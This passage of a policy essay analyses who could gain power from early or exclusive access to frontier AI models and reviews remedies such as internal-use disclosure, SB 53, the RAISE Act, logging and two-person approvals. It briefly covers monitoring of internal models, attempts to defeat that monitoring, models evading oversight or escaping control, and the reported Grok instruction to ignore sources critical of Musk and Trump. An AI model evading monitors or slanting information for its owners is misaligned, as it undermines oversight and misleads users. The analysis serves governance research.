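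Whom someone needs a lead over also depends on their goal. An executive who wants to outwit journalists needs a lead over the public, while one who wants to overpower the government needs a lead over intelligence agencies that may have seen the same model before its release. Companies often have a lead over the public, but nobody has shown that any company has a long lead over every other developer and the state.

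Automated AI research could lengthen a lead. Suppose a company starts *L* months ahead of a rival, measured by how long the rival would need to catch up at the normal pace. The company's research then runs at *a* times the normal pace and the rival's at *b* times. After *t* months:

lead = L + (a − b) × t

Stix and colleagues give an example in which AI raises the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold. The company then fits a year of normal progress into six months, so *a* is 2. If it starts three months ahead and its rival gets no help from AI, its lead after six months is 3 + (2 − 1) × 6, or nine months. If the rival's research runs at 1.8 times the normal pace, the lead is only 4.2 months.

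The size of the speedup therefore matters less than the difference between two companies' speedups. In 2026 that difference was probably small among the leading developers, since OpenAI also used AI heavily in its research and each company could buy its competitors' public models. It would grow if one company stopped selling its best research model and that model was far better than anything on the market. The formula assumes steady rates, but a faster company might hit a limit, such as a shortage of chips, or its speedup might keep growing as each model helps build the next.

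### What outlasts a lead

Most advantages fade as competitors release equally capable models, software makers fix their flaws, and opponents copy successful campaigns. A trading firm that gets a model a week early may make a lot of money that week, then lose its advantage once other firms have the same idea.

A temporary lead can still produce a lasting gain if its holder uses it to get something that doesn't depend on the model. A firm keeps the profit it made during its lead. An election winner holds office for years, even if the losing side gets the same AI the day after the vote. Someone who steals a secret still knows it after others get the model, and a law passed with the help of better lobbying remains until someone repeals it.

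Opponents can still fight gains like these by winning the next election or suing. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with gains that remove those options. A leader with loyal AI systems might no longer need the generals or senior officials who could otherwise force a change. People whose labour has no economic value cannot strike effectively, and a society that depends on one company's AI may be unable to switch it off. A leader's values could even outlive the leader if they were built into AI systems.

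Little of this applies yet. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, so even a very successful AI company starts far from dominating the world. People still do most work and can refuse to do it. Hardware looks like the most durable advantage today. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and a rival can copy a model's abilities much faster than it can build that much capacity.

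### The seven tiers compared

The table applies the premises to each tier as it stood in late 2026. It covers only use of the models, not the power to decide who else gets them.

| Tier | Can do what rivals can't | Free to misuse it | Has time to act | Gain can outlast the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff and leadership | Yes, especially in AI research, because some models never leave the company | Staff: hard, because the company monitors them. Leaders: easier, because they oversee the monitoring | Weeks to months, or longer if leaders delay a release | Yes, if the model helps to build a better successor |
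| Trusted testers and partners | Yes in hacking and biology, though competitors may be partners too | Hard, because the developer keeps records and can end access | Months, because public models block the same abilities | Slightly, through safer systems and more customers |
| Government evaluators | Briefly, when they test a model without safeguards | Unclear, because the rules on keeping results are secret | Up to 30 days under the US preview | Yes, if an agency keeps an attack that a test produced |
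| Defense and intelligence customers | Yes, mainly because of their data and legal powers | Easier than for most, because secrecy hides their use from outsiders | Yes, because their data advantage does not end with a public release | Yes, because they can act on what they learn about people |
| Enterprises | Rarely, except on problems that reward a huge budget | Partly, because public safeguards still apply | Days at most from early commercial access | Mostly as ordinary profits |
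| Consumers | No, because everyone can buy the same model | Partly, because filters and usage limits apply | No lead over other customers | Rarely, because rivals can do the same |
| Open-weight users | No, because closed models are stronger | Yes, because nobody monitors them and they can retrain the model | No lead, except over people who use no AI | Not from a lead, but nobody can take the model away |

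Company leaders come closest to meeting every premise, followed by intelligence agencies. Leaders have the best models but no police or army. Agencies may have an older model, but they can use it with powers that no company has.

Partners get hacking tools that are far more exclusive than anything an ordinary enterprise can buy, but records, narrow terms and the presence of competitors in the same program limit what they can do. Open-weight users are free to do almost anything with the model, but their access isn't exclusive because everyone else has the same freedom.

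### Deciding who else gets the model

People who decide who can use a model can gain an advantage without using it themselves. A minister who has never used a chatbot could delay a rival's access or give a friendly company early access. Gatekeepers can create an exclusive advantage for a favoured group and make it last longer by keeping others out.

In the United States this power is mostly informal. Leicht argues in the essay *Locked Down* (August 2026) that the executive order mainly gives officials the option to intervene. Once the NSA sees models first, officials can slow a release without banning it, for example by taking longer over tests or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. Leicht also writes that the government stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing. About 150 organisations joined in June, so either the block was temporary or it applied to another group.

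The June directive is the clearest test of this power. The government cut off every customer from Anthropic's best models within hours, which no company could have done to the government. But it lifted the controls after 18 days, and customers could use other models in the meantime. Leicht thinks a future lockdown could be more stable, because a government with the best AI could use it to watch for rival projects and monitor advanced chips. That is plausible for large data centres, but models that people abroad have already downloaded would be harder to monitor.

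Developers have further control because they shape what their models tell everyone else. Stix and colleagues cite reports that xAI's Grok 3 at one point had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer apparently confirmed this. The instructions favoured Musk, who owned xAI, and Trump, his political ally at the time, though the reports don't show who ordered them.

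Outsiders found that instruction because it was crude and the product was public. A bias built into the weights would be harder to find. Chen and colleagues also worry about this kind of control, because people increasingly ask AI systems for political information, and whoever controls a widely used system could run a persuasion campaign through it. Giving everyone access to the model would not help, because it would enlarge the campaign's audience.

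### Five hard cases

Stix and colleagues describe the case of an executive with an unreleased model. The premises about ability and time look fairly strong here, because the executive may have a model well ahead of anything on sale and can postpone its release to preserve the lead. It is uncertain whether anyone would stop misuse, since outsiders cannot see the logs and the executive may control the people who can.

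The weakest part of the argument is how much power an executive would gain from access to the model. An executive could use it to make the company richer, lobby more effectively and build a stronger successor, all of which might be legal. Taking over a state would require overcoming institutions that have repeatedly shown they can hurt AI companies. In 2026 the US government shut down Anthropic's main product and excluded the company from Pentagon contracts, even though Anthropic had some of the best models in the world. The realistic danger for now is a large increase in corporate influence that outsiders notice late. A coup becomes more plausible if governments and armies come to depend on the company's systems.

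**A head of government with a 30-day preview** would have little time to use the model, the preview is meant for testing, and the US framework reportedly requires detailed access logs. A president who wanted to use the model against the opposition would need help from officials who could refuse or leak, although a president can replace many of them. The president would probably gain most by using the month to find software flaws and keep them for later. Political advice from the new model would add little to what the president's staff could get from a public one.

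The preview is more dangerous as a source of leverage over others than as early access to a better model. A president who can delay a launch can ask the developer for favours, and the developer may agree without being threatened. The president also has access to intelligence data all year. For weakening opponents, applying a good public model to that data is probably more useful than having a better model for 30 days.

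**A bank with partner access** can use Mythos to find flaws in its own systems, and perhaps in software that other banks use. This gives it an advantage over a bank without access, but using Mythos to attack a competitor would be a serious crime that the developer's records could expose. Even an undetected attack would be more useful for stealing money or secrets than for gaining political power.

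The legitimate gain from partner access is better security. If smaller banks suffered repeated attacks, some of their customers might move to larger banks and stay there even after everyone had the same tools. But small banks have some political influence. Leicht says their worries about cybersecurity drew Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent into AI policy, and the executive order promised to help community banks. Partner access can therefore be unfair to competitors without threatening democracy much.

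A rich campaign using a public model can pay for more agents, more tests of each message and more conversations with voters, but its opponents can use the same model. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, says 39 candidates for Congress reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, despite the limits that leading AI companies set on campaign use. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

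AI might narrow the gap between rich and poor campaigns. Campaigns & Elections' *The Campaign Trends to Watch in 2026* reports that some people in the industry expect automation to make professional voter targeting and analysis affordable for candidates in local races. Campaigns that couldn't afford analysts would gain more from this than campaigns that already have them. But if persuasion depends on the number of personal conversations, the richer side can pay for more of them. The experiments by Chen and colleagues don't show what happens when two campaigns send chatbots to the same voter.

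Willingness to use AI may matter more than money. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that Republicans would use AI much more than Democrats and might gain a systematic advantage. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that by April the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Gemini. The Democrats chose that restriction and could lift it in a day, so it is a difference in adoption, not access. A party could still lose an election because it used AI less, and the winner would remain in office even after the losing party became willing to use it.

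An opposition party might have only an open-weight model, either because it works in a country that American developers don't serve or because its government controls who gets their models. The party could still use it to draft speeches, translate leaflets and check the government's budget. The best open models of late 2026 do well on short tasks, and the much older models in Chen's experiment were already more persuasive than campaign videos.

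The party would be in much more danger if the government used a stronger model to break into its computers. An open model could help the party look for weaknesses, but the government might find one that the party had missed, and a single successful attack could be enough. If the party rents computing power to run its model, the government may be able to pressure the cloud provider. Buying its own chips would take hundreds of thousands of dollars and a safe place to keep them. And no model gives the party police files or the power to make arrests. Open weights therefore reduce the party's disadvantage in advice and persuasion, but most of its disadvantage in hacking and surveillance remains.

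### When wide access is the danger

Giving everyone the same abilities also gives them to people who want to do harm. Leicht expects that, without intervention, open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the same dangers as today's frontier models. 80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated access could reduce some dangers, because fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons and a sole developer would have less reason to neglect safety to beat competitors.

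These real benefits make sharing everything a poor answer to the argument about power. A biological attack might need only one person with the right knowledge and materials, whereas a coup needs a plan, an opportunity and the acquiescence of many institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. It adds that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, and that anyone who predicts either outcome has to explain why the available ways to correct an abuse would fail.

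Concentration also creates safety risks, however. 80,000 Hours notes that if one actor might end up with most of the power, everyone else could become more willing to take risks to avoid losing. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. A sole developer would be safer only if it used the time it gained to be careful, and nobody could force it to do so.

Wide access can help attackers, and restricted access can give a few users exclusive power. How to weigh these dangers depends on the ability. Wide access to political advice and persuasion gives attackers little that they lack, and it stops one party from having those tools to itself. The case for restriction is much stronger in biology, because defences take years to build and most people have no use for the dangerous knowledge. Hacking falls in between, because a restriction helps while defenders are repairing their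 software but gives those with access an exclusive weapon for as long as it lasts.

Sharing a capability among 200 organisations, including rivals and some foreign ones, keeps it from most criminals without giving it to any one faction. Glasswing came fairly close to this for hacking. Nothing similar exists for AI research, where the strongest models stay with the companies that built them. Keeping those models private lets a few companies extend their lead, but publishing them could speed up every developer, including careless ones.

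## Rules that would expose or narrow the advantage

Company leaders and intelligence agencies come closest to meeting all four premises of the power argument, so rules are most useful if they cover those two groups. Most of the proposed rules would make misuse harder to hide, but few would take the better model away from its holder or shorten the time the holder has to act.

| Remedy | What it weakens | Status in early December 2026 | Main cost |
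|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to regulators on internal use | Freedom to misuse a model | Law in California, and in New York from January 1, 2027 | Staff time, and another place for secrets to leak from |
| Public facts about internal models | Freedom to misuse a model | Company policy in part, otherwise a proposal | Clues for rivals |
| Logs, and approval by more than one person | Freedom to misuse a model | OpenAI's policy for model weights, otherwise a proposal | Delay, and less privacy for staff |
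| The same usage rules for leaders as for customers | Freedom to misuse a model | OpenAI's policy for some filters, otherwise a proposal | Slower research that needs unfiltered models |
| Published partner criteria and appeals | A government's power to favour one group | Proposal | Slower approvals |
| Reports to legislatures | Freedom to misuse a model | Law in two states, mainly for totals of serious incidents | Little |
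| Access for courts, legislatures, opposition parties, the press and allies | An ability that rivals lack | Proposal | More people who could leak or misuse it |
| Shorter lags before public release | Time to act | Each company's choice | Less time for defenders to prepare |

None of these rules directly stops a gain made through early access from lasting after others catch up, though early disclosure would give voters and courts more time to undo that gain.

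### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues list four categories of facts that developers should disclose about internal models. They count a model as internal if it does important work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy it too. Both Mythos 5 and Model 2 would therefore count.

The first category is capabilities. A developer would report how its internal models relate to its public ones, where the internal models are far ahead, how they score on a few tests of AI research, and what share of its internal computing goes to running them. Outsiders would then see that a lead exists. The disclosures could also reveal a company's research strategy, and news of a sudden shift of computing towards internal use might push rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rough figures, publishing after a short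 delay, or giving the sensitive numbers only to regulators and auditors.

Disclosures about usage would cover the kinds of tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. They would help outsiders judge how much damage a misaligned model could do. They would be less useful against a scheming executive, because the label "research assistance" is broad enough to cover a political project.

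For safety mitigations, a developer would describe its monitoring, how it has tried to defeat that monitoring, and how its models score on tests for misalignment. Too much detail would help people get around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider a company's methods for training good behaviour mostly safe to publish, but say it should share the workings of its monitors only through secure channels.

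Governance matters most to the argument about power. This category covers prohibited uses, how staff can report concerns, and who can use the models. But the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would put first don't include who has access. They cover the worrying behaviour a company watches for, the gap between internal and public models, the safety measures, and human review of training changes. That list is reasonable if the main fear is a misaligned model, but the number and seniority of users would be more informative about the risk of a few people misusing an obedient one. Disclosing those details would also give rivals almost nothing they could copy.

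Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Quarterly reports alone could have missed the entire 42 days that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the company announced Project Glasswing.

Some of this already happens voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. That would address the biggest weakness of disclosure, that outsiders usually can't check it.

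### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table compares both laws with the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. It draws on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

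| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General plan for managing risk | Public, and must cover internal use | Public, and must cover internal use | Covers a model's whole lifecycle, but only at a high level |
| Reports on internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to another schedule | Part of a detailed model report, due when a model goes on the market |
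| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also makes developers register every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

The public learns much less than regulators do. In both states, a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it lets outsiders use that model. The summaries about internal use are exempt from public records laws.

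The state laws also target a different danger. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An executive's use of an internal model to swing an election would not fit the definition. Even a cyberattack might not count if the executive directed it closely, because the model would then have human oversight. Both laws also exclude the lawful activity of the federal government.

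OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for SB 53 and the EU code, lists election interference under "harmful manipulation". But OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. The framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that those models get around oversight.

### Three gaps and a threshold

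Kwon and Casper identify three ways internal models can escape these rules, one of which is unclear scope. Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which probably includes internal deployment. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a memo supporting that reading. The boundaries remain untested, and a company could try to describe everyday use as research.

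Assessments also go out of date. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change looked important. The company itself decides whether the changes add up to something it must disclose.

The hardest gap to close is in what regulators know, because they can't ask for documents about a model they have never heard of. New York's register lists companies but not their internal models, and both states receive summaries without the test data behind them. A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody.

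Kwon and Casper describe several possible fixes. A law could apply once a model does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive systems, or runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would depend on the company to report this honestly. The law could instead apply once the company has spent a certain amount of computing power running the model, which is easier to check but a poorer guide to danger. Using both tests would make sense, since a company would then have to misreport how it uses the model and also hide how much computing power it spends to avoid the rule.

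On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, which the state laws also count. So some very capable models fall outside both states' definitions of a frontier model. McCandlish added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules.

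Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. The change would help for a while, but better algorithms will eventually let developers train strong models below the new threshold too. A test of what a model can do would stay useful longer. California's technology department must recommend any updates to the definition by January 1, 2027.

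### Limits on insiders

A company's leaders can misuse a model most easily if nobody else has to agree and nobody keeps a record. OpenAI's framework addresses part of this. The company protects unreleased weights with encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. It also limits who can use unreleased models, reviews those permissions regularly, screens employees and contractors, and watches for unusual activity.

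These measures are mainly designed to stop theft. Someone who copies the weights needs a colleague's approval, but the framework doesn't mention one for an executive who wants to use an unreleased model for an unusual purpose. A stronger rule would require a second person, who does not report to the requester, to approve any use without the normal safeguards. The approval would cover a stated task and then expire.

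The same principle could apply to logs. A board committee or an outside evaluator could hold a copy, so that a chief executive couldn't just tell the log's keepers to ignore it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record every job that runs on their chips, including, for example, the user, the model and the chip time. They want the records to show how much computing goes into making AI more capable, but the records could also reveal a large project that no department admits to running.

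Leaders could also follow the same usage rules as customers. OpenAI applies the same biology and hacking filters to employees as to the public, and could extend this practice to political manipulation and surveillance. Some staff need exceptions, such as safety researchers who may have to study a model that refuses nothing, but an executive writing a lobbying plan has no comparable need.

The rules would cause little disruption, since few people need unfiltered models and most of their requests can wait a day. Privacy is a fairer concern, because executives discuss lawsuits, salaries and mergers with their models. A reviewer should therefore see only the conversations that automated checks flag, and should be required to keep them confidential.

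Company policies like these can become legally binding. California and New York both require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and can fine those that don't. If a company put a two-person rule for executives into its framework, the state could enforce it. The company could still change the framework later, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

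### Limits on governments

The trusted-partner program under Executive Order 14409 has no public eligibility criteria. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST, the federal standards institute, write and publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Companies would qualify based on what they do. A refused applicant could then compare itself with those the government accepted, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

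Liu also objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and relevant experts, but the extra step would take time and money. The centres do not depend on AI developers for funding, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting government pressure.

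An appeal would give refused applicants more protection. At a minimum, the government would have to give a written reason and meet a deadline, and someone outside the office that refused access would have to review the decision. If the reason was secret, a reviewer with a security clearance could read it in private. The refusal could stay in force until the appeal ended, so appeals need not endanger anyone. An appeal against a halted release is harder to design, because the developer may lose most of the benefit of the release during weeks of waiting.

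State laws already require reports to legislatures, though not on who gets access. From 2027 California must send its legislature yearly totals of serious AI incidents. New York's reports start in 2028 and go to both majority and minority leaders, so the governing party cannot keep the information to itself. A federal report could show both parties in Congress how many partners the government had approved and refused, and how long it had delayed each release, without revealing how a model attacks software.

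Courts need information about particular cases. A rule could require an agency that asks a judge for a warrant to disclose when it used an AI model to pick the target and what data the model used. Without that rule, the judge may approve a warrant based on a conclusion that nobody has checked.

### Who else could get access

Wider access would narrow the advantage, which depends on the holder having something rivals can't match. Releasing models sooner would also leave the holder less time to act, but companies have been moving toward later release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. If staff keep using newer models during the pause, their lead over the public will grow.

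A company can also narrow the gap by slowing its own staff. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it learns to act as an assistant. Companies would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share. He noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as coding. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build a much stronger model for its staff.

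Another approach is to give early access to the institutions that check power. Courts could use a frontier model to examine AI-generated evidence, and legislators could use it to question an agency's claims. Newspapers could search large leaks, and opposition parties could look for security flaws in their own computer systems. No state law or EU rule described here gives any of these groups early access.

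A code-scanning service like Claude Security, offered to parliaments and parties, would reduce a government's advantage in hacking them. They wouldn't need the weights or a model that writes attacks. The service would do less about surveillance.

Choosing the recipients is the difficult part. A rule could include every party with seats in the legislature, which leaves little room for favouritism but excludes new parties. It is less clear who counts as the press, and a government that licensed newspapers for AI access would gain a way to punish them. It may be better to shorten the wait for everyone than to single out the press. Courts and legislatures should pay for their access, under contracts that a developer can't end during a case or an inquiry into its own conduct.

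Allied governments need reliable access as much as early access. Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union both lost access in 2026 because of decisions made in Washington. An agreement could guarantee notice before a cutoff, a written reason and a quick review, with an exception for emergencies. The United States would give up some freedom to act, but allies would have less reason to build their defences around Chinese open models.

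### Leaks, delays and companies that cheat

Companies worry that disclosure would help their rivals, and this is a real drawback. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluator confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could accelerate other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe how the redactions affected its findings.

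That is a workable compromise, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. A regulator who could read the full version would be a further check. SB 53 and the RAISE Act take a step in this direction by requiring companies to explain redactions in the documents they must publish, as far as they safely can, and to keep the complete text for five years.

Sharing confidential reports with more officials also creates more chances for a leak. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More states could then spot a problem, but one break-in might expose several companies' reports. Regulators can limit the damage by collecting only descriptions of safeguards and test results, and leaving details of working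 attacks and unrepaired flaws with the people who fix them.

Extra approvals could also slow down defenders. A hospital under attack can't wait for a committee to decide whether it is a trusted partner. Emergency access, with a review a few days later, would handle most of these cases. Published criteria could save time, because organisations could prepare their applications before they needed help.

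The most serious objection is that only honest companies will obey. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, the first fine is at most about 0.2% of annual revenue. California's maximum is also $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Fines this small would hardly deter a company that expected to gain a lasting lead over its rivals.

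Kwon and Casper suggest making fines rise with revenue and holding executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent their internal systems. Both would be stronger deterrents, but only if someone discovers the lie, which makes insiders essential. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks and requires an anonymous way for them to raise concerns. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from these protections, even though contractors may use model versions that the public can't. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in the RAISE Act.

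Enforcement also requires staff. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened registration on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The law lets the office charge developers for its running costs, so lack of money need not keep it small.

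State rules can't do much about a secret project in another country, and foreign companies may ignore them. But the companies with the strongest known models are American, and their leaders are among the people these rules are meant to restrain. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is persuasive if the duties grow stricter as regulators learn more.

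Congress could also override the states. In October, Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill written by Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The draft was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have displaced so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing nothing.
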